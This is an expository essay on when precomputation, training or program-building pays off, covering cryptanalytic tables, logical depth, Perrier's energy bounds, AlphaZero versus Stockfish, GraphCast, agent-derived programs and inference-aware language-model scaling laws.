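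Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, describe an earlier attempt to fix the problem by counting storage. In 1994 the cryptographers Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway published a definition that counted only an attack's running time, so an attack could contain a table of all the keys and find the right one almost at once. In a later version they also counted the length of the attack program, including any tables.

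Bernstein and Lange showed that this revision doesn't go far enough. Their main example is AES-128, a widely used cipher with 2¹²⁸ keys. Hellman's method would need about 2⁸⁶ stored table entries and 2⁸⁶ steps to find a key, so the attack's difficulty is about 2⁸⁶ under the revised definition. But making the tables takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as trying every key. The attack therefore doesn't endanger AES users, even though the definition counts the cipher as broken.

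Such errors matter because they don't affect every cipher equally. For example, many encryption systems use elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects defined over a number system. When that number system has 2²¹⁰ elements, a known attack takes 2⁹¹ steps instead of the expected 2¹⁰⁴, so specialists consider a system with 2²¹¹ elements much safer. Another attack on the smaller system takes only 2⁷⁰ steps to run but 2¹⁴⁰ steps to find. If the steps needed to find it are ignored, this attack sets the security level, and moving to the larger system seems to bring almost no benefit.

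Bernstein and Lange argue that ignoring precomputation can weaken security. Some people defend the practice as cautious, since underestimating an attacker's work merely leads users to choose longer keys, but longer keys slow down a user's computer, so most users have a limit. Their example is DSA, a system for digital signatures that relies on two large numbers, typically of 3,072 and 256 bits. If precomputation is treated as free, the 256-bit number looks too short. A user whose computer can't take on more work would lengthen it to about 330 bits and shorten the other to about 2,705. Once precomputation is counted, this change makes the signatures several bits weaker.

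Precomputation adds little to each attack when enough attacks share it, as was true of Hellman's machine, but on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve even a trillion attacks are not enough. The precomputation takes 2¹⁷⁰ steps, and each attack afterward takes 2⁸⁵. Divided among 2⁴⁰ keys (about a trillion), the precomputation still adds 2¹³⁰ steps per key, more than the 2¹²⁸ steps of a conventional attack on one key. Attackers can also save work without precomputation by attacking many keys together, because progress on one key helps with the next. For a trillion keys, that would take about 2¹⁴⁸ steps in total, about four million times fewer than the precomputation alone.

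Bernstein and Lange recommend two changes. One is a stricter charge for storage, which multiplies the area of a computer chip by the time it runs. Michael Wiener's *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* raised the same issue by asking what an algorithm costs if it needs n steps and n units of memory. If memory takes up space on a chip for the whole run, the answer can be as high as n². One of the AES tables has 2⁴³ entries and takes 2⁴³ steps to search, so its area multiplied by its time is about 2⁸⁶. It also covers about 2⁸⁶ keys. Processors filling the same area could have tested that many keys in the same time, so the table has no advantage. (Hellman's machine could still save money because it used cheap tape and worked on 100 keys at once.)

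Even this measure misses some precomputation. There is probably a 192-bit string that slightly improves an attacker's chance of telling AES output from random data. The string would take almost no space to store, but finding it by the best known method would mean testing about 2¹⁸⁹ strings with 2¹²⁸ calculations each.

Their other change addresses this by including the work needed to produce an attack. An attack counts only if a small program could produce it with a limited amount of computation. Without the limit on size, the program could contain the finished attack, and without the limit on computation, the precomputation would again go uncounted.

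### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure in 1988 that combines size and time in a similar way. The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Its logical depth is roughly the time that this program takes to run. (Bennett's full definition also allows for programs that are slightly longer than the shortest.) Two objects with equally short descriptions can have very different depths:

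| Object | Description length | Work beyond printing |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Short | Almost none |
| A million random digits | Long | Almost none |
| Table of ten-digit sums | Short | About 10 steps per entry |
| Hellman's tables | Short, if the starting keys follow a simple pattern | About a million encipherments per chain |

Random digits have a long description because the shortest program has to contain all of them, but printing them takes no further work. A short program can produce Hellman's tables, but only after an enormous calculation. The tapes store the results of that work, so anyone who has them can skip the calculation.

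Bennett wanted a measure that distinguishes a system in which complex behavior has already happened from one that is merely capable of it. A computer with blank tapes could produce Hellman's tables, but tapes that already hold the tables are evidence that some computer has done so. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012) applies this idea to nature and proposes logical depth as the quantity that increases.

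Depth is still a poor measure of how much work it took to make an object. It depends on the running time of the shortest program that prints the object, so it leaves out failed attempts and wasted effort. It can also leave out necessary work. A program that searched for the 192-bit string would have to include the rules of AES, which would almost certainly take more than 192 bits to write down. The shortest program therefore just prints the string, and the string counts as shallow despite the immense search needed to find it. Similarly, if a model's training data take up much more space than its parameters, the shortest program that prints the parameters may not involve training at all.

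### Perrier's energy bounds

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), Elija Perrier tries to measure both making and running a system in the same unit, joules. Perrier divides a system's power consumption by its score on a weighted set of tasks. The theory starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Real computers release far more, so Perrier multiplies the minimum by an overhead factor.

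*Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) adds the cost of preparing a system for a class of related tasks. Perrier calls a reusable structure that reduces the work on such a class an "algorithmic catalyst." Like a chemical catalyst, it speeds up a process without being consumed. Perrier proves three main results about these catalysts, given here without some small constants.

The first result limits the speed-up. Let μ be the number of bits of information that the system contains about the class of tasks. It measures how much shorter a description of the class becomes for someone who already has the system. If Γ is the factor by which the system reduces the work, then

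log₂ Γ ≤ μ.

Perrier assumes that a solver has to search for a program that captures the structure of the tasks, and that each extra bit in this program doubles the search. Each bit the solver already has can therefore at most halve the work, so ten bits can speed up the search by a factor of at most 1,024.

The next result gives the least energy needed to put that information into the system:

energy of preparation ≥ h × ε × (μ − δ).

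Here ε is Landauer's minimum heat per bit, h is the hardware overhead, and δ is the information about the tasks that the training data and other inputs supply. Any other information about the tasks has to come from operations that erase bits, which release heat. If δ is larger than μ, the minimum is zero.

Combining the two gives a lower bound on the break-even count:

n* ≥ h × ε × (log₂ Γ − δ) / (E × (1 − 1/Γ) − R).

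E is the energy the old system uses per task, and R is the energy needed to reset the new system after each use. This is the ordinary break-even formula, the minimum energy of preparation divided by the energy saved per use. If resetting uses up all the savings, the new system never breaks even.

### Why a stored table fails Perrier's test

A structure counts as a catalyst only if its speed-up lasts as the number of different tasks grows without limit. A table of fixed size fails this test because it doesn't help with tasks it doesn't contain. Suppose a table holds the answers to 1,000 tasks, each lookup takes 1 unit of compute, and solving a task from scratch takes 100. On those 1,000 tasks, the speed-up is 100. On 10,000 tasks that include those 1,000, the total falls from 1,000,000 units to 901,000, a speed-up of 1.11. On a million tasks, the speed-up is about 1.001.

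This is a good reason to distinguish a table from a method, but it doesn't cover every table. There are only 10²⁰ ways to add two ten-digit numbers, so a complete table contains every such sum. Block's machine likewise covers every conversation of up to an hour. To rule out these tables, we have to include longer numbers and longer conversations, or count the work of making the tables. People also often ask the same questions, so a small table of answers to common questions can save a lot of work in practice even though it fails the test.

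### The 100-variable example

Perrier illustrates the theory with 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables. The task is to find values that satisfy all the conditions. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

In the example, all formulas in the class have the same 1,024 solutions. These solutions follow a regular pattern, which a system can store as eleven strings of 100 bits, or 1,100 bits in total. A system with this pattern goes through only 1,024 assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰, so it needs about 2⁹⁰ times less work. The bound allows a speed-up of up to 2¹¹⁰⁰, so it is very loose here.

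Suppose the training data consist of five of the solutions. They supply 500 of the 1,100 bits, which leaves 600. With a hardware overhead of a billion, Perrier obtains these figures:

| | Energy |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, per formula | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules |
| Search using the stored pattern, per formula | 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules |
| Minimum for adding the missing 600 bits | 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules |

Exhaustive search would take a trillion kilowatt-hours for one formula, while the minimum energy needed for preparation is a few billionths of a joule. The lower bound on the number of uses needed to break even is therefore far below one. If the training data contain eleven suitably varied solutions, they determine the whole pattern, and the minimum energy needed for preparation drops to zero.

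### What the bound leaves out

That zero is the main weakness of using the bound to account for training. Perrier counts training data, source code and design specifications as inputs, and the bound adds nothing for the information they supply. A language model gets most of what it knows from its training data, so the bound may assign little or nothing to its training. It also leaves out the resources people used to produce the data.

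The bound can be zero even when information is very hard to extract. Every formula in Perrier's class has exactly the same solutions, so a single formula contains all the information about the pattern. If the training data included one formula and no solutions, the bound would again be zero, but finding the pattern by exhaustive search would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules. Similarly, the rules of DES completely determine Hellman's tables, so anyone who has the rules already has all the information in the tables, and the bound doesn't count the year of computing that made them. Logical depth was meant to measure this kind of omitted work.

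Even when the information isn't free, the theoretical minimum is tiny compared with the energy used in real training. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, and every bit is new information about its tasks. With Perrier's overhead factor of a billion, the minimum is about 46 joules. Training a large language model takes gigawatt-hours, and one gigawatt-hour is 3.6 trillion joules. Perrier notes that the theory covers only the heat from erasing information, not all the electricity that the hardware draws. It gives a lower bound, so the much higher energy use of real training doesn't contradict it, but a break-even count based on that bound can be far too low.

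The example's huge savings also depend on the comparison with exhaustive search. Practical 3-SAT solvers already avoided checking most assignments when Perrier's paper appeared in April 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, with a machine-checked proof that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found. The algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables, so for large enough formulas the number of steps grows more slowly than 2^(n/10), 2^(n/100) or any similar exponential. We can't work out from this bound how many steps a formula with 100 variables would take. If a solver needed 2⁴⁰ steps, each formula would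 take about 3 joules at Perrier's overhead instead of 3.6 × 10¹⁸. The stored pattern would still save nearly all of that energy, and finding it with the same solver would take about as much energy as solving one formula.

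## When does a learned system become cheaper than a hand-built program?

A 3-SAT solver, like most chess programs and weather simulations, works out each problem from scratch. Programmers write the method once, and the computer runs the whole search or calculation every time. A learned system can skip much of that work. Its developers train it on many solved problems, or let it practice, until it can answer a new problem almost directly. Training adds to the one-time work but usually reduces the work per use. After enough uses, the learned system takes less work in total, as long as its answers are good enough to replace the hand-built program's.

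### Reusing earlier work

Researchers call this approach amortized inference, using "inference" in its older sense of drawing conclusions from evidence. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasts it with "memoryless" methods, which take as long to answer a question the second time as the first. People don't reason like that. Most people struggle to make sense of a well-known picture of black and white blotches, but once they have found the Dalmatian in it, they see it immediately every time.

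Gershman and Goodman tested whether people also reuse a conclusion when the next question is different. They showed 146 people a chart of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does and 0.3 if not. One question was about a mid-ranking officer, given what that officer's two subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general, given the same evidence plus what the general's other deputy had done.

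The first answer is a step toward the second. If both subordinates defected, for example, the chance that their superior defected is (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.84. Someone who remembers that number needs only the top half of the chart to work out the chance that the general defected, rather than having to start again from the bottom. That chance is 0.80 if the other deputy defected too.

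Half of the participants answered the easier question first, and their answers to it partly predicted their answers to the harder one, with a correlation of 0.28. The other half answered the harder question first and showed no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people who had already answered the easier question were also faster on the harder one, relative to a control question of the same form. These effects are modest and involve reusing a single stored answer. Gershman and Goodman note that storing every conclusion could take too much memory, so it makes sense to store those that come up often.

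A system can do more of its computation before it receives the first question. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes algorithms that first learn to run a probability model backward, from observations to their causes, and can then quickly answer a wide range of questions about it. Training a neural network goes further, because it produces one function that covers every problem of a certain kind, including problems that never came up in training. The function has a limited size and has to handle all these problems, so it usually fits each of them less well than a separate calculation would. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the amortization gap.

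*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, applies the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It calls long reasoning at the time of answering "un-amortized inference," but says this is an analogy. DatologyAI trained a model with 4 billion parameters on data selected for short, correct answers. The model uses about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size that reasons at length. DatologyAI's model is right 69.1% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B 70.4%, but DatologyAI's model uses 0.41 trillion FLOP per correct answer, compared with 14.58 trillion for Qwen3.5-4B. These figures leave out training and data selection, so they don't give a break-even count.

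### How much search does training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for teaching a neural network a game by having it play against itself. During training, a search uses the network to look ahead from each position and finds better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict the results of the search, which improves later searches.

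Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using roughly 500 hours of graphics-card time, and saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training. The copies played each other about 700 million times. To anchor the ratings, Jones also had the best copies play MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Jones then varied how many positions some of the 9×9 networks could search when choosing a move, from 1 to 512.

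In Jones's experiments, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, if one network takes 1,000,000 units of computation to train and 1,500 per move, an equally strong one takes 10,000,000 to train and 100 per move. The second uses 9,000,000 more units in training and 1,400 fewer per move, so it breaks even after about 6,400 moves, or 160 games of 40 moves each.

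The same rate gives the best training budget for any number of moves. Write T for the cost of training, s for the cost of search per move and n for the number of moves, so that the total cost is T + ns. Since the logarithm of 15 to base 10 is about 1.18, raising T by 1% lowers s by about 1.18%. The extra training is worth buying as long as 1% of T is less than 1.18% of ns. The total is therefore lowest when

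T = 1.18 × ns.

At the best split between training and search, training uses a little over half of the total compute, however many moves the network will play. If the number of moves grows 100-fold, the best amount of training compute grows only about 8-fold, and the search per move shrinks to about a twelfth.

Jones expected computing during play to be much "cheaper" than computing in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise, so anyone who needs only one move is better off searching.

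The rate of 15 to 10 may not carry over to other games, because Hex has simple rules and the best networks reached perfect play on these small boards. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports related experiments with AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago. If the pattern in those games also held for chess and Go, DeepMind could have gotten stronger play from the same training time by using networks up to 100 times larger. But a larger network needs more computation to evaluate each position, which matters when time per move is limited. For language models, where sampling many answers takes the place of search, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that small models with long training are the better choice under heavy use.

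### AlphaZero against Stockfish

The best-known contest between a learned system and a hand-built program was the chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Stockfish is a free program that many volunteers have improved over the years. The version that AlphaZero played judged a position by adding up points for features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It also used a very fast search and many rules for deciding which moves to ignore, and it could use a precomputed table of perfect moves for all endings with up to six pieces.

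*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, starting with only the rules, played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and passed Stockfish's level after four hours. The games ran on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Newer TPUs adjusted the network, 64 of them according to the 2017 paper and 16 according to VentureBeat's account of the 2018 version.

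In the 2018 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest, according to DeepMind (2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Both programs had 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero also had four TPUs. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

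If we count positions examined, AlphaZero makes up for its training, compared with Stockfish, after about five three-hour games. Each move in its self-play games took 40 milliseconds and 800 simulated continuations. If each TPU made one move every 40 milliseconds, the 5,000 TPUs made about 4 billion moves in nine hours, or 92 per game, and examined some 3 trillion positions. Stockfish examines that many in 15 hours. But counting positions understates AlphaZero's computing, because it runs each one through a large neural network, which takes far more computing than Stockfish's formula.

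Comparing costs in money is fairer, though the prices in this example are invented. Suppose a TPU costs $1 an hour and a machine with 44 cores costs $2. Self-play took 45,000 TPU-hours, or $45,000. The newer TPUs add so little that we can leave them out. In a game with three hours for each side, AlphaZero then costs $18 and Stockfish $6. At equal thinking time, AlphaZero costs more to make and run, but it plays better chess.

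We can compare costs at similar strength by giving AlphaZero less time. AlphaZero was still well ahead when Stockfish had ten times as long, and Stockfish began to outscore it only with 30 times as long. With 18 minutes instead of three hours, AlphaZero costs $1.80 per game, $4.20 less than Stockfish, and the savings cover the cost of its self-play after about 10,700 games.

So far Stockfish's development has been free. Its developers test a proposed change by having the old and new versions play thousands of games on volunteers' computers, in a system called Fishtest. At the prices above, AlphaZero's $45,000 would buy 990,000 core-hours, or 113 years on a single core. By mid-2018 volunteers had given Fishtest more than 1,000 years of processor time, worth about $400,000. Charging for those tests reverses the ranking again:

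| One-time costs that count | AlphaZero | Stockfish | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | AlphaZero from the first game |
| Self-play | $45,000 | $0 | Stockfish up to about 10,700 games, then AlphaZero |
| Self-play and Fishtest | $45,000 | $400,000 | AlphaZero at any number of games |

The table leaves out the human work behind both programs. Stockfish draws on decades of work by chess programmers, and DeepMind's researchers had developed most of AlphaZero's method on Go. The result also depends on the hourly price of a TPU. Above $4.50 an hour, AlphaZero costs more per game than Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time, so it never recovers its training cost through cheaper games.

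DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so its training cost is spread over relatively few games. Self-play comes to $45 per game over the 1,000 games of the match. But anyone can download Stockfish, and people have used it to play and analyze an enormous number of games, so even $400,000 adds almost nothing to the cost of each one.

### Chess without search

AlphaZero still searches when it plays. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search altogether in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games that people had played online and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict these estimates from the position alone. The largest version, with 270 million parameters,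 predicts the value of every legal move and plays the one with the highest value.

Ruoss and colleagues also timed their networks and several other players. The ratings in the table use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much as that opponent. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero.

| Player | Search | Time per move | Elo |
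|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 15 ms | 2,025 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 57 ms | 2,299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing moves directly | No | 4 ms | 2,292 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 116 ms | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 1,525 ms | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 1,501 ms | 2,935 |

The large transformer is about 27 times as fast as the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. Its amortization gap is 412 Elo points, so it would score about 9% in a match against that version. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people.

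Stockfish spent 8,864 days, or 766 million seconds, producing the training data. The transformer saves about 1.47 seconds per move, so it must play 522 million moves, or 13 million games of 40 moves, to make up for the data alone. That is close to the 530 million positions in the training set, because Stockfish spent about as long on each training position as it would spend on a move. A table of stored answers would likewise need as many uses as it has entries, but the transformer can also play positions it has never seen. Training the transformer also took 128 TPUs, which raises the break-even number of moves.

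Even that count favors the transformer, because Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including the hopeless ones, which is not how people normally run it. When Stockfish allocates 1.5 seconds among the moves itself, it gains 224 points. It could probably match the transformer's 2,299 in a small fraction of that time, and if it needed less than 57 milliseconds, the transformer would never break even. Ruoss and colleagues say that their models are too slow to be practical and that they were not trying to build a competitive chess program.

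The transformer also needs some help from Stockfish during play. In a position where many moves win, it can keep switching between winning plans without ever finishing the game. When it estimates that each of its top five moves has at least a 99% chance of winning, Stockfish chooses the move instead.

Stockfish is no longer purely hand-built. Stockfish 16 judges positions with a small neural network that learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, into which programmers had written human knowledge of chess. Stockfish 16 then produced the data for the large transformer. If we count Stockfish's 8,864 days as part of the transformer's training, it is hard to say why we should leave out the programmers' work.

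### Weather forecasts and weak baselines

Conventional weather forecasting uses a hand-built program that divides the atmosphere into cells, calculates from the laws of physics how each cell changes over a few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day in question. GraphCast, a neural network from DeepMind, instead learned from past records to predict the weather six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using its own predictions as input.

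Lam and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* that training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or roughly 21,500 TPU-hours. A ten-day forecast then takes less than a minute on one TPU. If a conventional forecast occupied 200 machines for an hour, and a machine-hour cost the same as a TPU-hour, GraphCast would break even after about 108 forecasts, or 54 days at two forecasts a day. GraphCast was also more accurate than the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of the 1,380 measures compared.

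GraphCast's training cost leaves out the cost of producing its data. It learned from 39 years of weather maps that the European Centre had made by combining observations with its own physical simulation, much as the chess transformer learned from Stockfish. Each forecast also starts from a map of the current weather, which is made by conventional methods too. Weather services would make such maps anyway, and climate scientists use the old ones for other purposes, so GraphCast's fair share is much less than the full cost of making them. But replacing the physical simulation completely would require another source of maps.

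GraphCast was tested against the best system available, but many learned simulators have been tested against weaker ones. In *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 had compared the learned system with a weak version of that method.

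A fair comparison should match the learned system and the conventional solver on either accuracy or running time, and should use a conventional solver that is efficient for the problem. Researchers often break the first rule by running the conventional solver on a much finer grid than it needs to match the learned system's accuracy. In a three-dimensional simulation, doubling the width of the cells leaves an eighth as many cells, and the solver can often take time steps twice as long, so the work falls about 16-fold.

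A weak baseline distorts a break-even count even more than it distorts a claimed speed-up. Suppose a learned system takes 100,000 seconds to train and 0.1 seconds per problem, while the conventional solver takes 100 seconds per problem. The learned system is 1,000 times as fast and breaks even after about 1,000 problems. If a better solver reaches the same accuracy in one second, the learned system is still ten times as fast, but it now needs about 111,000 problems to break even. If the better solver takes 0.1 seconds, the learned system never breaks even because it saves no time on each problem.

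### Programs that replace an agent

In chess and weather forecasting, the learned system usually has the higher one-time cost. When a general AI model already exists, building a program for one particular job has the higher one-time cost, because the model can do the job immediately. However, the model's reasoning adds a running cost each time it does the job.

Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, studied agents that operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. Such an agent plans every step of a task from scratch, even if it did the same task yesterday. Suh and colleagues had AI models turn a record of one attempt into a program. Ordinary code handles the steps that stay the same, and the program calls a model only to find a button on the screen or to check whether a step worked. Other models then review test runs to find the first mistake, and a coding model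 repairs the program. This repeats until the test runs pass or the budget runs out.

This comparison uses the same formula for amortized cost as the first section, C/n + c. On a set of tasks with scientific software, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, a program cost $2.03 to build on average and about half a cent per run. The agent cost 8.1 cents per run, so the program broke even after 26.8 runs. With the more expensive Claude Opus 5, building a program cost $5.68, but the agent cost 52 cents per run, so the break-even count fell to 11.2. Across two sets of tasks and both models, the program broke even after 3.1 to 26.8 runs when measured in money and 8.6 to 16.9 runs when measured in time.

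In these tests the program often did better than the agent. On the scientific tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 29.6% of tasks in all three attempts, and the programs completed 42.6%. A program has fewer chances to go wrong because its steps are set in code. The programs did worse on a third set of tasks, which take skilled people more than an hour on average. They succeeded in all three attempts on 16.8% of these tasks, compared with 22.4% for the agent. The agents' records averaged 158 steps, and the models lost information when turning them into programs of about 970 lines. A program that fails at its task has no break-even count.

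The count also depends on what qualifies as another run of the same task. Suh and colleagues built programs on variations of a task, then tested them on the held-out original. When the variations changed details such as dates or file names, 55% of the programs worked in all three attempts. The rest would need to be repaired or replaced before the cost of building them could be spread over the original task too.

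Suh and colleagues set the agent's one-time cost at zero, "ignoring the costs of model training." That is reasonable for someone who pays a company for each use of a model, and the program's builders used the same models. Including training costs would still affect the agent and the program differently, because the agent uses a large model at every step and the finished program rarely does.

### A program that costs more to run

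A program doesn't always save on running costs. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) built a program to help small language models with customer service and similar work. They collected 539 successful examples of a larger model doing these tasks. Other large models turned the examples into 37 small operations and a library of rules, and an automatic search combined them into a program. The program guides a model's reasoning or checks its proposed actions, so the model still has to run. It works with different models without changing their parameters.

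The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which means training each model further on the same examples. Bhat and colleagues did this for three models. Which method costs less to prepare depends on whether the unsuccessful attempts count:

| What was prepared | Computation |
|---|---|
| One shared program, including the search | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning one model, final version only | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ to 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
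| Fine-tuning one model, including all 24 trial runs | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ to 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

If we count only the final versions, fine-tuning all three models takes at most 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a third of what the program took. With the trial runs included, fine-tuning takes 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than three times as much as the program. The second comparison is fairer because the program's figure also includes candidates the search rejected. It still leaves out the compute used by the large models that wrote the operations and rules, and the work of the people who wrote the first version of the program by hand.

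A fine-tuned model uses about as much computation per task as it did before fine-tuning. With the program, a task takes 4.7 to 9.8 times as much, partly because the program makes more than 100 calls to a separate small model. If each of the three models handles a third of the tasks, the program adds an average of about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per task. Preparing the program takes 6.6 × 10¹⁹ fewer FLOP than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning uses less computation overall after about 18,500 tasks. For anyone with only one of the smaller models, fine-tuning uses less from the start.

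The program costs several times as much per attempt, but on a test of technical support for phone customers, the three models solved 93% to 94% of tasks with it, compared with 47% to 51% after fine-tuning. Someone who needs those tasks solved may find that worth the extra cost. On the other two tests neither method was clearly better, so the extra running cost is harder to justify.

### What does it cost to write a program?

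Programmers' labor is the main one-time cost of most hand-built programs, but estimates in FLOP or electricity leave it out. These estimates do include computing, the largest one-time cost of learned systems, so they make learned systems look worse than they should. A few experienced programmers working for a year can cost more than AlphaZero's self-play did at the prices assumed above.

AI models that write code are now lowering the cost of building programs. Suppose a large program would once have taken eight engineers 18 months. At $200,000 a year each, their labor would have cost $2.4 million. If one engineer can now write it with AI in four months, the engineer's time costs about $67,000. With another $100,000 for the use of AI models, the total is about $167,000.

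If the program saves 10 cents per use compared with asking a general model, the drop in cost reduces the number of uses needed to break even from 24 million to about 1.7 million. Savings on this scale make it worth automating many jobs that nobody would have written a program for.

Lowering the cost of programming changes the break-even point much less when the learned system has a very high training cost. If the toy system B cost 100 to program instead of 1,000, its break-even count with A would rise only from 99,900 uses to 99,990, because nearly all of the difference in upfront cost comes from the million spent training A.

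A low programming cost can also leave out earlier work. If the new program replaces an old one, the old one's authors had already worked out much of what the new one should do.

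## How does the number of uses decide which language model is cheapest?

A company that wants a language model of a certain quality can often choose between a larger model and a smaller one trained on more text. The smaller model may cost more to train, but it costs less per use. The company sets both costs when it picks the model's size and the amount of training text, so it has to guess before training how much people will use the model.

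### Estimating the two costs

Write N for the number of parameters in a model and D for the number of tokens it trains on. The usual estimates of the computation are

training: 6ND FLOP

use: 2N FLOP per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the operation counts for both running and training a model. To run the model on a token, the computer does a forward pass, in which it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass through the network to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so each training token takes about six operations per parameter in total.

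If the model processes Q tokens in use, including the prompts it reads, its lifetime total is

6ND + 2NQ.

The total computation has the form F + cn, where F is the 6ND used in training, c is the 2N used to process each token after training, and n is Q, the number of those tokens. Training on one token takes as much computation as processing three in use, so use takes more computation than training once Q is more than three times D, whatever the size of the model.

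The estimates leave out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This computation is fairly small if the text has fewer than 12 times as many tokens as the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that requires a width of more than about 8,300. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the parameters used.

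### The Chinchilla rule

Developers track a model's quality during training by its loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked which N and D give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the results with the formula

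L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows.

Increasing either the number of parameters (N) or the number of training tokens (D) by 1% adds 1% to the training computation, 6ND. A given amount of computation therefore produces the lowest loss when a 1% increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount. Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at the same rate, and their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier advice was to use most of any extra computation for a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model would be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

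DeepMind trained two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also needs only a quarter as much computation per token, so Gopher would take more total computation however much the two models were used.

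Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned that the smaller model is also cheaper to use, but their calculation did not include Q. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget.

### Adding a lifetime of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D with the lowest lifetime total, 6ND + 2NQ. One percent more parameters raises both parts of that total, while one percent more training tokens raises only the first. At the cheapest combination,

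(loss saved by 1% more parameters) / (loss saved by 1% more tokens) = 1 + Q/(3D).

If nobody will use the model, Q is zero and the ratio is 1, which is the Chinchilla balance. If Q is three times D, the ratio is 2, so extra parameters are worth adding only if they lower the loss twice as much as extra text would. Heavy use therefore favors smaller models with longer training. No simple formula gives the best N and D, so Sardana and colleagues found them numerically.

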